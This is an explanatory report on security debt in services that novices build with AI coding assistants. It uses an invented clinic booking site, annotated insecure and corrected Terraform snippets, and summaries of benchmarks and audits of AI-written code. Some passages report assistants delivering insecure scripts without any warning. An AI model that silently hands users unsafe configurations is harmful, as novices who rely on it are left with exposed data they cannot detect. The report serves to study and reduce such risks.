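# Security debt in infrastructure that novices build with AI coding assistants

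## What security debt is and how a novice's service goes online

Security debt is the stock of known and unknown security flaws that remain unfixed in running systems. Researchers have written about it since the early 2010s, mostly in terms of the backlog that companies' own developers leave behind. People with no training in software operations or security now add to it too, because AI coding assistants can set up web services for them. These assistants are language-model tools that write code and configuration. When they work as agents, they also run commands and put the result online. A novice here is someone who lacks practice in running infrastructure, meaning the servers, databases, networks, domain names and permissions that an application runs on, though they may be an excellent nurse or accountant.

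Many novices work by vibe coding, which means they describe the software they want to an AI agent and read little or none of the code it writes. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced the term in February 2025 for a style in which programmers accept generated code with little inspection. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the term has since broadened to cover most building by conversation. For security, it matters who makes the decisions. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) separates vibe coding from AI-assisted programming, in which a developer still designs the application and reviews the changes. A vibe coder also leaves the design to the AI, including which parts of the system trust which others, and possibly nobody ever looks at those choices.

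Jha and colleagues divide this handover into six levels, from autocomplete at level 0 to an agent that starts its own maintenance work at level 5. From level 3, the agent runs commands, so a flaw can affect a real machine. At level 4, the person approves only the finished outcome, such as a deployed app. A novice who clicks "allow" on commands they don't understand is in practice at level 4, even if the tool asks permission at every step.

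### How many people build this way

The most detailed figures come from Lovable, a company whose website turns a chat into a working application. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026), published in August, reports more than 60 million projects since the company's launch in November 2024. *How did Lovable grow so fast?* (2026), by Verna, who runs growth at the company, reports that by November 2026 users were starting 1.2 million new projects a week, or roughly 170,000 a day, and that Lovable-built apps drew more than a billion visits a month. Deng and colleagues cite just over 100,000 new projects a day for early 2026, along with more than eight million users.

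Most of these people do not build software for a living. Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) draws on usage data from January 2025 to May 2026 and a May 2026 user survey. It reports that 80% of builders describe their roles as non-technical and that nearly two-thirds work outside the technology industry, in fields that include education, retail and healthcare.

These numbers are the company's own, as Stan (2026) noted in *Lovable*, written for the news site The Next Web. A non-technical role is only a rough stand-in for a novice, since some salespeople can run a server and many people with "developer" in their title have never configured a firewall. Projects are also not the same as running services, and many are surely an evening's experiment.

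The best available evidence on how many go live comes from Deng and colleagues, who collected 9,041 open-source applications that Claude Code or Lovable had almost entirely written. Of the 8,695 web applications among them, 984, or about 11%, had a publicly accessible deployment. That share can't be applied to all 60 million Lovable projects, because the researchers excluded tiny and undocumented projects, which probably go live less often. But even if only 1% of Lovable projects were online, that would be 600,000 sites, not counting those built with Bolt, Replit or command-line agents.

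### A booking site for a clinic

Suppose a volunteer at a small clinic types: "Make a website where patients can book appointments, and email them a reminder." The assistant proposes a plan and the volunteer agrees to it. Before the first patient can book, the clinic needs a rented server, a hosted database, the name booking.clinic.example and a key for an email service. (The clinic is invented, but not far-fetched. Deng and colleagues came across a live, vibe-coded platform for a healthcare provider that exposed a large volume of customer information.)

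The server is a computer in a provider's data center that runs the booking program day and night. It has a public IP address, a number that other computers on the internet use to reach it. Since one machine can run several programs, each connection carries a port number that identifies the program it is for. Encrypted web traffic normally arrives on port 443. Administrators usually log in remotely through port 22, and PostgreSQL, a common database program, uses port 5432. A firewall lets connections through to some ports and blocks the others. The booking site needs port 443 open to everybody and port 22 open only to whoever maintains the machine.

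The database holds the appointments, including names, phone numbers, times and perhaps the reason for the visit. "Hosted" means that a provider runs the database program and the clinic pays to use it. Traditionally, the clinic's server queries the database with a password and passes on only what each patient may see. Some hosted databases also let the patient's browser query them directly, using a key that is not secret because every visitor's browser receives it. The database itself then has to check who is making each request.

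A database controls access through access rules, settings that determine which user may read or change which data. Row-level security applies these rules to each row. In a clinic's database, for example, it can return an appointment only if the patient number on it matches the logged-in patient. Without such a rule, a visitor who knows how to alter the query can get everyone's appointments. Deng and colleagues cite a real case, CVE-2025-48757, an entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The databases behind Lovable-generated sites had row-level security so weak that strangers could read user data without logging in.

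Patients type a name to reach the booking site, so the clinic needs a DNS record. The Domain Name System (DNS) is the internet's directory of names, and the record for booking.clinic.example gives the server's address. Often one company manages the clinic's domain, including this record, and another rents out the server. The two accounts aren't linked, so if the clinic cancels the server, the record stays until somebody deletes it.

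The email key is a secret, meaning a password, key or token that grants access to whoever holds it. The booking program sends the key with each reminder, and the email service accepts any request that carries it. The key belongs on the server. If the assistant puts it in the code that browsers download, the reminders still go out, but a stranger can also use the key to send messages in the clinic's name.

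The volunteer could set this up by clicking through the providers' web pages. An agent can instead write a text file that declares the server, the firewall rules, the database and the DNS record. A tool such as Terraform then compares the file with what already exists and creates or changes whatever differs. This practice is called infrastructure as code. Jha and colleagues list editing such files, renting cloud resources and deploying to live systems among the things that agents do at the higher levels of autonomy. Infrastructure as code helps security because a person or a scanner can read the file before anything is created, but reusing the file repeats any mistake in it.

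Several settings can be wrong here without any effect that a patient would notice:

| Part | What the clinic needs | Unsafe setting with which booking still works |
|---|---|---|
| Port 22 on the server | Open to the maintainer only | Open to the whole internet |
| Port 5432 on the database | Open to the clinic's server only | Open to the whole internet |
| Appointments table | A rule that ties each row to its patient | No rule, so any visitor can read every row |
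| Email key | On the server | In the code that every browser downloads |

Each entry in the right-hand column is a latent misconfiguration, an unsafe setting that does not stop the service from working, so its owner sees no sign of a problem.

### From a single flaw to a debt

*Security Debt in Practice* (Boufaied, Ghaleb and Masood, 2025) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in design or implementation that an attacker can exploit to compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. For the clinic, that would mean an attacker reading the appointments, changing them, or taking the site offline. Security debt builds up when such weaknesses stay unresolved. If the volunteer notices the missing rule on launch day and adds it, the clinic had a vulnerability for an afternoon but has no debt from it.

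Security debt is therefore a stock, a quantity that exists on a given date, and is distinct from the rate at which new flaws arrive. If the booking site goes live with the four unsafe settings in the table, each month of changes adds one more flaw, and nobody fixes anything, then after a year the rate is still one a month and the stock is sixteen. A better assistant may lower the rate, but last year's unsafe settings remain until somebody changes them.

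The financial metaphor comes from technical debt, the older term for design choices that are convenient now but make later changes harder. If the assistant pastes the same date-handling code into six pages, the clinic has technical debt, and the interest is the extra work each time the date format changes. *Security Debt*, a review of 22 publications by Martinez, Quintano and colleagues (2021), found that security debt differs in its interest. The interest is accumulated risk, which does harm mainly when someone exploits the flaw. An open database port, for example, makes no extra work for the volunteer. Each kind of debt can also add to the other. If the assistant pastes a flawed login check into six pages and later corrects only five of them, an attacker can still get in through the sixth.

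The research literature mostly counts a flaw as debt even if nobody chose it or knows about it, although a debtor normally knows about the loan. Martinez and colleagues include limited solutions that a team adopts "intentionally or unintentionally". Boufaied and colleagues distinguish willful debt, a deliberate trade of safety for speed, from unintentional debt, which comes from a lack of awareness or training. Nearly all of a novice's debt is unintentional.

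Beyond that, the term is loosely defined. Ruohonen, Abdullahi and Tiwari (2025), in *Vulnerability Patching Across Software Products and Software Components*, call security debt "not a well-defined concept" and treat even unconfirmed flaws as an indirect sign of it. In their data on the software company Red Hat, 58 products and 299 components were still under investigation for 2024, and checking a flaw takes work even if it turns out not to apply. Kruke, in a set of lecture slides titled *Security Debt in Practice*, quotes a practitioner who held one hand high for the security goal and the other low for the current state, and called the space between them the debt. This description fits the clinic fairly well, except that the volunteer has never thought about what the security goal should be.

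### What the industry counts

The most prominent industry figures are based on a much narrower definition. Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) defines security debt as "known vulnerabilities left unresolved for more than a year". Veracode sells tools that scan and repair code, and its data cover 1.6 million applications that customers and open-source projects submitted to its platform. It found security debt in 82% of organizations, up from 74% a year earlier, and in 49% of applications that had been active for at least a year, up from 42%. Half of all flaws are still open after 243 days, and about 42% stay open long enough to become debt.

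Debt rose that year even though the share of applications with any flaw fell from 80% to 78% and repairs became slightly faster. Veracode mainly attributes the rise to flaws appearing faster than teams can fix them. It also says that organizations are testing more widely and so finding more flaws. Wider testing may therefore explain some of the increase, but the data do not show how much.

Veracode's definition can leave out flaws in a novice's site because it counts only known flaws past a one-year threshold. A database that has stood open since its launch three months ago is not yet debt. If nobody ever scans the clinic's site, its flaws never enter the count, and the site could run for ten years with no security debt. The definition is sensible for a company managing a backlog it has already found, but it cannot measure services that nobody has examined. The professional association ISACA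 uses a broader definition. Its *Security Debt the Unseen Risk Undermining Cyber Resilience* describes the debt as the accumulated risk from outdated systems, postponed fixes, unpatched flaws and underfunded security programs, with no minimum age.

### Why nobody notices

Access settings that are too loose are harder to notice than ones that are too strict. If the rule on the appointments table is too strict, patients see an empty calendar, someone phones the clinic, and the volunteer pastes the complaint into the chat. The calendar looks normal when the rule is too loose, so the complaints that reach the volunteer all push toward looser settings. Much of the agent's own feedback has the same bias. Jha and colleagues describe the usual loop, in which the model receives error messages, failing tests and logs, then revises its work and tries again. An open port produces no error message, and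 it causes a failing test only if someone has written a test for it.

The request doesn't mention this either. For *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) built prototypes with these tools and found that the generated requirements looked polished but often omitted qualities such as security and performance. The assistant then built only what the requirements covered. One group's experience with a few prototypes can't show how often this happens, but the mechanism applies easily to the clinic. The volunteer asked for appointments and reminders but never wrote that patients must not read one another's bookings, because that seemed obvious.

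The clinic may not notice even a theft of its data, because copying the appointments table leaves the original in place and the site keeps taking bookings as usual.

The volunteer also does not know that such checks exist. A professional server administrator would try to reach port 5432 from an outside connection, or log in as one patient and request another's appointment. Either test takes minutes, but the volunteer has no reason to think of it. Boufaied and colleagues found that earlier studies, which dealt largely with software professionals, cite lack of security awareness more often than any other cause of security debt. Some platforms now check without being asked, and Lovable lists automatic and scheduled security scans among the features it has added since December 2025, but these platforms cannot check a server that the volunteer rents elsewhere.

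## Writing the infrastructure configuration: what assistants produce by default

Suppose the clinic's assistant rents the server from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and declares it in Terraform. Patients need to reach the website, the volunteer needs to log in for maintenance, and every night the booking program saves a copy of the appointments to a bucket, which is AWS's name for a folder in online storage. This part of the file does all of that and is unsafe in two places:

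```
resource "aws_security_group" "booking" {
  ingress {
    from_port   = 443
    to_port     = 443
    protocol    = "tcp"
    cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
  }
  ingress {
    from_port   = 22
    to_port     = 22
    protocol    = "tcp"
    cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
  }
}

resource "aws_iam_role_policy" "booking" {
  role   = aws_iam_role.booking.id
  policy = jsonencode({
    Version   = "2012-10-17"
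    Statement = [{
      Effect   = "Allow"
      Action   = "*"
      Resource = "*"
    }]
  })
}
```

(A complete file would also declare the server, its role and a rule for outgoing traffic.)

Each `resource` line declares one thing for Terraform to create, and the two names after it are its type and a nickname. An `aws_security_group` is a firewall, and each `ingress` block allows one kind of incoming traffic. `from_port` and `to_port` set the range of ports, so 443 in both means port 443 alone. The protocol, `tcp`, is the kind of connection browsers and login programs normally use. `cidr_blocks` lists the addresses that may connect. An address has 32 bits, and the number after the slash is how many of them must match, so `/0` admits every address on the internet, which is right for port 443 but not for port 22.

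The second resource sets permissions. The `role` line names the identity that the server uses for requests to AWS. `jsonencode` converts its contents to the format that AWS expects, and `Version` is the date of that format. `Effect` grants the permission, `Action` lists the operations it covers, and `Resource` identifies what those operations can affect. An asterisk means "all", so any program on this server, or any attacker who takes one over, can delete the database, create a new administrator or rent a hundred machines at the clinic's expense.

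The corrected version changes three lines:

```
  ingress {
    from_port   = 22
    to_port     = 22
    protocol    = "tcp"
    cidr_blocks = ["203.0.113.7/32"]
  }

    Statement = [{
      Effect   = "Allow"
      Action   = "s3:PutObject"
      Resource = "arn:aws:s3:::clinic-backups/*"
    }]
```

With `/32`, all 32 bits must match, so only the volunteer's own connection gets through. `s3:PutObject` is the operation that stores a file, and the long name beginning with `arn` stands for everything in the bucket `clinic-backups`. An attacker who got into the booking program could still read the appointments, since the program can, and could overwrite old backups, but could not reach the rest of the clinic's account.

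Patients can book with either version, but the strict one can lock the volunteer out because many home internet addresses change from time to time. *GENSIAC* (Li, Grella and colleagues, 2025) defines nine common weaknesses in infrastructure code, and the two faults here roughly match two of them, "unrestricted IP address" and "admin by default".

Checkov, Trivy and KICS are widely used scanners that can catch both faults. Each checks the file against a list of rules and reports a finding for each broken rule. Some rules matter much more than others. Checkov, for instance, has a rule that every firewall rule should have a written description, so it would report a finding even for the corrected file.

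### A comparison with files that people wrote

Since carefully written files also produce findings, a count for AI-written files means little without a count for human-written files to compare it with. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) built a benchmark called GenIaC-SecBench to provide that comparison. It has 100 written requests, 60 for a single service and 40 for systems with many parts. Shaw sent them to 12 configurations of nine models from six companies, with some models tested in more than one reasoning mode. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, along with small open models such as Llama 3. The standing instruction told the model to act as a senior cloud engineer and write production-ready code, but did not mention security.

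This produced 1,196 files. Four of the complex requests needed answers longer than the model's maximum output. Shaw ran Checkov, Trivy and KICS on every file and got 38,803 findings, then ran the same scanners on 634 human-written templates from three public repositories of reference and production-style infrastructure.

The measure is density, the number of findings from all three scanners divided by the number of resources the file declares. Raw counts would make the model that writes least look safest. Microsoft's small Phi-3 had the fewest findings because it produced almost nothing a scanner could read.

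But density also depends on the size of the file. Among the human templates, it falls from 4.51 findings per resource in files with one resource to 1.10 in files with twenty or more. One likely reason is that large files contain many small connecting pieces for which scanners have few rules. So size alone changes the density fourfold, with no AI involved. The AI-written files averaged about three resources for simple requests and about 50 for complex ones, against 5.3 for the human templates. Shaw therefore compared files only with others of similar size:

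| Resources declared in the file | AI density divided by human density |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 to 5 | 2.3 |
| 6 to 10 | 1.8 |
| 11 to 20 | 2.3 |
| 20 or more | 1.4 (could be chance) |

Averaged over these groups, all 12 configurations were between 3.21 and 3.87 times the human baseline. Shaw concludes that switching to another model would not help much, and points out that the gap is widest in short snippets, which people are least likely to review carefully.

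### How well the result holds up

The overall figure depends heavily on the smallest files. Five of the six groups have ratios of 2.4 or less, so an average near 3.5 is possible only if the one-resource files carry at least 44% of the weight. The measurement is also least reliable for those files. Shaw's program for counting resources works best on Terraform. It found an average of 0.9 resources in AI-written CloudFormation files (AWS's own format) and 1.15 in Kubernetes files, which Shaw acknowledges is too low. If a file declares ten resources and the program counts one, the file goes into the one-resource group with ten resources' worth of findings. Shaw leaves a comparison for each format to future work. For now, a ratio of about two, as in the middle groups, seems safer to rely on than the 4.9 for one-resource files.

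The wording of the requests is a bigger problem. By Shaw's count, 52 of the 100 asked for something insecure, such as a server with a public address and an open login port. A model that opens the port in that case has followed instructions. Another 33 asked for something protective, and only 15 described just a function, as the clinic's volunteer did. Shaw's first version of the study described all the requests as purely functional. Chauhan, whose *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) covers AI repairs to such files, audited Shaw's published data and corrected this.

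Chauhan sorted the 100 requests by different rules, into groups of 49, 41 and 10, and agreed with Shaw on 75 of them. For the requests that ask for something insecure, the two sortings give almost the same ratio to the human baseline, 3.72 and 3.73. For the function-only requests, Shaw's sorting gives 4.0 and Chauhan's gives 2.5. Only this group shows what a model does when nobody mentions security, and it has just 149 or 103 files, depending on the sorting, spread over 12 configurations. Shaw therefore says that the benchmark can't isolate default behavior. With the insecure requests removed, though, every configuration still has at least 2.4 times the human density under either sorting.

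Many of these files would also fail to deploy, since only 27% to 35% of those from the leading models passed a basic validity check. In practice an agent would get an error message and rewrite the file, perhaps several times, but the benchmark doesn't track the security settings through those rewrites.

A scanner finding also doesn't necessarily mean that the configuration can be exploited. Trivy and KICS grade their findings by severity, and about 18% of those findings were high or critical, while half were low or informational. Checkov's free version doesn't grade severity.

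The human-written templates come from public reference repositories and were not written for the same requests. Some may be deliberately minimal examples. They don't show what the clinic's volunteer would have produced without an assistant.

### Whether more reasoning helps

Several vendors offer a mode, often called extended thinking, in which the model works through a problem before it answers. Many users try to get the same effect for free by adding "think step by step" to the request. Shaw ran Claude Opus 4.6 in its standard mode, with that phrase added, and with extended thinking.

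On the 60 simple requests, extended thinking cut density by 13.2%, and the added sentence cut it by 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from chance. On the complex requests, extended thinking cut density by 14.2%, but this could be chance because there were only 31 comparable pairs of files. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had 10.2% lower density on simple requests and 2.0% higher density on complex ones, but neither difference is reliable.

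A 13% cut would bring a ratio of 3.5 down to about 3.0. The effect may be so small partly because the model barely used the mode. For simple requests, the median answer was 886 tokens (word fragments) long, and the model used 29 tokens for reasoning. For complex requests, it used 151 tokens for reasoning, and the answers were about 18,500 tokens long.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, may account for part of the 13% gain. Extended thinking requires a temperature of 1.0, while the other two arms ran at 0.2. *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a study for the security company IOActive, found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly better on security at 1.0 than at 0.2 (59.1% against 56.4%) without any thinking mode. The null result for "think step by step" is also uncertain, since one of Shaw's regressions put that arm 27% below the standard mode,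 with a margin of error that extends almost to no difference.

### When scanners disagree

Shaw ran three scanners on the same files, and Trivy reported about 23% fewer findings than either of the others. A researcher who uses only one scanner is defining "secure" by that scanner's rules, so the choice of scanner can determine the result.

The clearest case comes from Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, who tested seven models in May 2026 on 17 AWS tasks involving storage, encryption keys and networks. They wrote each request at three levels. The first had no security wording, the second gave general guidelines such as "encrypt the data", and the third named the exact scanner rules and the settings that satisfy them. A file passed only if the scanner found nothing wrong in the whole of it, though for Trivy they ignored findings below medium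 severity. These are the numbers of files that passed for the three commercial models:

| Model | Scanner | No security wording | General guidelines | Exact rules named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Checkov | 0 | 4 | 31 of 134 (23.1%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Trivy | 4 | 105 | 124 of 134 (92.5%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Checkov | 0 | 0 | 2 of 106 (1.9%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Trivy | 5 | 78 | 84 of 106 (79.2%) |
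| GPT-5.4 | Checkov | 0 | 0 | 2 of 146 (1.4%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Trivy | 2 | 51 | 24 of 146 (16.4%) |

(Vargas and colleagues label the first model "Claude Opus 4", but the version they called was 4.5.)

The percentages on the right apply to users who can list the scanner's rules in advance. A novice's request looks more like the prompts in the first column, where almost nothing passed. The two scanners also gave different results. With the exact rules in the prompt, 69% of Claude's files passed Trivy but failed Checkov, and no file from any model passed Checkov but failed Trivy.

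Checkov most often flagged missing notification settings on storage buckets, followed by the lack of a second copy in another region and missing network traffic logs. A bank might need all three, but the clinic could do without the first two and be no easier to break into. A Checkov pass rate of zero therefore does not mean that every file had a weakness an attacker could use. The rise in Trivy passes from 4 to 105 is probably better news, because it came from general advice that an assistant's maker could include in every request.

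*Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code* (Hase, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Mitsubishi Electric study, used Checkov alone on a larger set of tasks. It gave 458 requests to 11 models, with versions dated from July 2024 to December 2025, and allowed each model up to five attempts, returning the error messages from a validity check each time. With retries, some recent models reached 80% to 90% valid files even on harder tasks, but the security findings remained, typically five to fifteen per file. About 70% of them were informational or low in severity, about 30% were medium or high, and none was critical. The study has no human baseline and doesn't adjust its counts for configuration size, so it can't settle whether newer models write less secure configurations. GPT-5-mini's files had 3,925 rule violations and those of CodeLlama, a 2024 model, had 2,227, but GPT-5-mini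 also declared more resources.

Validity errors return to the model automatically, and scanner findings can too if somebody connects a scanner. When Vargas and colleagues returned the findings to GPT-5.4 for one round of corrections, its pass rate on Trivy rose from 17.7% to 61.4%. Chauhan asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick to repair 70 faulty files, and counted a repair only if it removed the fault and added no new one. With one attempt, 32% to 50% of repairs succeeded, depending on the model and the prompt. With the scanner's result returned for up to two more attempts, 68% to 92% succeeded. One file declared an unencrypted disk. Sonnet 4.6 first removed the server's public address, which looks like a security improvement but left the disk unencrypted. It found the right fix on the second attempt, after the scanner reported the same fault again.

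### Passwords, server settings and deployment files

Early tests of assistants on this kind of work were informal. In August 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits published *Provisioning cloud infrastructure the wrong way, but faster*, which describes a test of what assistants give a newcomer who wants a Windows server on Microsoft's cloud. ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet both wrote Terraform with the administrator's password in the file, though Claude added a reminder to change it. When asked for random passwords, ChatGPT wrote a list that only looked random, and another user could well get the same list. The test consisted of one engineer's chats over a few days, with models that are long out of date, so it is useful mainly as a starting point for the larger studies.

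Some of those studies concern Ansible and Puppet, tools that install and configure programs on an existing server. In *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026) gave 89 requests modeled on insecure scripts from GitHub to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Many of the requests explicitly asked for something unsafe, such as an outdated method of password encryption. Only 7% of the generated scripts were secure. Adding the word "secure" to the requests raised this to 17% for GPT-4o and 8% for Gemini.

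As in Shaw's benchmark, this is partly because the assistants follow instructions, but an assistant can follow an instruction and still warn of the danger. GPT-4o delivered an insecure script without a warning in 75% of cases and with a warning in 17%. For Gemini, the shares were 56% and 37%.

In *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, a neutral request for Ansible code to install the web server Tomcat. They compared the results with 119 human-written versions from a public library. On a security score from 0 to 1, the models' average works out at about 0.60 and the human average at about 0.64. The gap is small, and the comparison includes only one file from each model. Still, none of the 16 models used Ansible's encrypted store for passwords,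 and six never set permissions on the files they created.

They then repeated the exercise with official hardening rules in the prompt and added the database program MongoDB. Twelve of the 16 models failed to produce correct code that met the requirements. Claude Opus 4 satisfied 95% of the rules for Tomcat and all of them for MongoDB, while the best human-written files satisfied 24% and 43%. The comparison favors the model, though, because its Tomcat prompt ran to about 1,700 words and spelled out the required settings, and there is no sign that the human authors were trying to follow those rules.

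IOActive reports the worst figures for files that package and release software. Flood gave 730 requests that didn't mention security to 27 configurations, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and several coding applications, and checked the resulting code with 72 automated detectors. Of the 405 Dockerfiles, which package a program with everything it needs to run, 97.8% counted as vulnerable, as did 71.8% of the 432 Terraform files. The most common failures in the Terraform files involved cloud databases, including some open to the internet. Overall, infrastructure code scored 40.5% on security, compared with 60.8% for typical AI-written code.

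These numbers are best read as rough estimates. The 405 Dockerfiles came from only 15 different requests. IOActive used its own detectors, ran no human-written files through them, and reports the average score as 58.1%, 58.9% and 59.8% in different places. The ranking is also odd because it puts StarCoder2, a small open model from 2024, ahead of GPT-5.4. Perhaps the detectors favor models that write less code, just as Phi-3 looked safe because it wrote less.

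Two of Flood's other results matter for novices, although they cover all kinds of code. The first is that models did better inside coding applications. GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% on its own and 78.7% in OpenAI's Codex app, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 55.9% to 63.4% in Claude Code. Most of the studies above tested models on their own, so they may overstate the problem for people who use such products. The second is that output varied between attempts. When Flood repeated requests five times at the highest temperature, 13.8% of the tests got full marks on some attempts and zero on others, so two clinics that type the same request could get different firewalls.

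### Why the defaults are loose

The usual explanation is that models learn from public code, much of which is permissive. *TerraProbe* (2026) cites a survey that found the admin-by-default pattern in 84.5% of the Terraform repositories it examined. Konala and colleagues add that training rewards code that is well-formed and works, without checking whether it is safe. Li and colleagues have some evidence that different training data helps. After they trained the open model CodeLlama further on examples with the weaknesses marked, its score for recognizing them rose from about 0.3 to between 0.77 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4, without that training, scored 0.55 to 0.59.

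Permissive public code may not fully explain the problem, however, because the models did worse than Shaw's human-written templates, which are also public code. Either those templates come from better repositories than the average that models learn from, or something else adds to the problem.

Tutorials may be one source of these defaults. Tutorial writers want the example to work for every reader on the first try, so they open port 22 to the world and use a password such as "changeme", perhaps with a note to fix this later. An assistant that reproduces this style would do worst on short, single-purpose snippets, which is where Shaw found the widest gap. None of these studies tested this explanation, and Firouzi and colleagues offer a weak reason to doubt it. They found that the two models' code was much more similar to each other (73%) than to accepted answers on Stack Overflow (41%), so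 the models were not reproducing those answers word for word.

Models also over-generate, meaning that they declare more infrastructure than the task needs. This raises the total number of findings, though it can't explain a higher density, which already divides by size. For example, if a person declares five resources with two findings each and a model declares 15 with three each, the person's file has 10 findings and the model's has 45. Shaw's model-written files averaged 13 to 36 resources, compared with about five in the human templates. The pattern also appears in real projects. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 proposed changes to infrastructure code on GitHub from January 2025 to May 2026 and found that those from AI agents were about four times larger than those from people.

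Larger amounts of code are not always worse in quality, at least where developers review them. Barrak and colleagues compared 2,645 pairs of agent and human changes from the same projects. Both introduced wasteful patterns, such as oversized machines or logs kept forever, about equally often (10.4% for agents and 10.3% for humans). The study did not compare security flaws, and novices have no one to review their code.

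Some loose settings come from missing information. Li and colleagues observe that many weaknesses in infrastructure code can't be fixed without more details from the user. To write the strict version of the clinic's file, the assistant needs to know the volunteer's internet address and exactly which operations the booking program will perform. The volunteer's request includes neither, and the settings `0.0.0.0/0` and `"*"` work without them.

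## Building and changing the application: how flaws get in

Researchers have tested the security of AI-written application code for longer than that of infrastructure files. In 2021 a team gave GitHub Copilot, an early assistant that completed code as a programmer typed, 89 risky scenarios and found about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs vulnerable, as Andročec (2026) recounts in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*. Veracode now regularly gives models ordinary programming tasks that don't mention security and checks the answers for four kinds of flaw. The average pass rate stayed near 55% for about a year and reached 62% in October 2026, when Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared the top score of 73% (Veracode, 2026). Some of that rise may only reflect a different set of models, since Veracode tested 11 in July and 18 in October, as Vonk (2026) points out in *AI-written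 code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*. Two other benchmarks use harder tasks. In BaxBench, models write a complete backend, the part of an application that runs on the server, and testers then attack it. In the original tests, with models of the generation of OpenAI's o1, roughly half of the working backends were successfully attacked. In SusVibes, which *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) introduced, agents add features to existing projects, and only 11.8% of the strongest agent's solutions were secure. The features were all ones that a human developer had once built insecurely, so the figure describes hard cases more than everyday requests.

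### An audit of 200 live applications

In all these tests, researchers chose the tasks. Deng and colleagues instead examined applications that people had built for their own purposes and put online, a situation much closer to the clinic's.

To find projects built with AI, Deng and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for traces that the tools leave. Claude Code, for example, creates a settings folder in a project, and Lovable writes its name into the header of the web page. The search returned 74,800 projects, of which 38,078 passed filters for size and documentation. The researchers then kept only the 9,041 projects in which AI had written the first version and at least 90% of both the recorded changes and the lines of code.

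These projects are large for how quickly they were made. The median one has 8,254 lines of code in 100 files, with a little over eight days between its first and last recorded changes. Reading it once at five seconds per line would take more than eleven hours.

From the 984 web applications that were online, Deng and colleagues drew 200 at random and audited them in four stages:

1. AI agents read the code of each application four times. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so with two different sets of security instructions, and so did GitHub Copilot with GPT-5.3-Codex. Their 800 reports contained 11,150 suspected flaws.
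2. The researchers, with AI help, merged duplicates and dropped any flaw that AI had not introduced. This left 2,125.
3. Another agent traced whether a visitor's input could reach each flaw, and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live site. This left 1,287.
4. Two of the researchers checked every remaining case independently, in the code and on the site, and kept it only if both judged it exploitable. This left 1,186.

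The 1,186 vulnerabilities therefore meet a much stricter standard than the scanner findings in the infrastructure studies, where nobody tried the attack.

An audit can also miss flaws. Two outside security researchers reviewed 20 of the projects without seeing the audit's results and found nothing it had missed, but with so few projects, the miss rate could still be as high as about 15%. The auditing agents also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice application. Because Juice Shop is public, the models' training data may have included some of those flaws, though Deng and colleagues point out that others became known only after the models' training had ended.

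Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and half of those had six or more. The two researchers rated 18.5% of the vulnerabilities Critical and 47.3% High. Broken access control, which lets a user read or change something that should be off limits, was the largest group, with 339 vulnerabilities across 64% of the applications. Injection, in which the program treats text typed by a visitor as a command, accounted for 199 vulnerabilities, and authentication failures, in which the program does not properly check who somebody is, accounted for 176. Each of these affected more than half of the applications.

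Small applications had fewer vulnerabilities but more per line of code. Those with up to 5,000 lines had about two each, or 0.85 per 1,000 lines, while those with more than 20,000 lines had about twelve each, or 0.22 per 1,000 lines. The clinic's booking site would probably be in the small group, which included only 15 applications.

### What the audit can't settle

All 200 applications are open source, and private projects may have more or fewer vulnerabilities. Some vulnerabilities in the sample exist only because the code is public, such as a password file that anyone on GitHub can download. The sample also covers only two tools, Claude Code and Lovable. Deng and colleagues found broadly similar results for both, but have no data on Bolt, Replit or other tools.

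The study also doesn't separate novices from professionals. Many people who use a command-line agent are professional programmers, and a repository doesn't record its owner's training. If professionals built a good share of these sites, novices' sites could well be worse, though nobody has checked.

The study also has no comparison with human-written applications. Deng and colleagues print reference rates from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on web security, but warn against comparing them directly with their own results. OWASP reports broken access control in 3.74% of applications, against 64% in the study. However, four AI audits of the full source code plus attacks on the live site will find far more flaws than the routine testing behind most industry data.

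The audit covered only an application's code and the site that the code produced. If a novice opens a database port through a provider's website, the repository doesn't record that setting, so it would probably not appear among the 1,186 vulnerabilities. Only 135 of them (11%) were in configuration. The rest were in the program itself, and more than half were in the part that runs on the server.

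### Eight ways a flaw arose

For each vulnerability, two of the researchers read the faulty code, the history of changes that produced it and any comments nearby, and described how it had come about. They then merged their labels into eight failure modes:

| Failure mode | What happened | Vulnerabilities | Critical or High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | Safe code needed a rule that nobody had stated | 658 | 58% |
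| Demo-oriented design | The design was good enough for a demonstration | 174 | 79% |
| Incomplete change propagation | A protection reached some of the code but not all of it | 110 | 66% |
| Function-fix side effects | A repair for a visible error weakened a protection | 100 | 77% |
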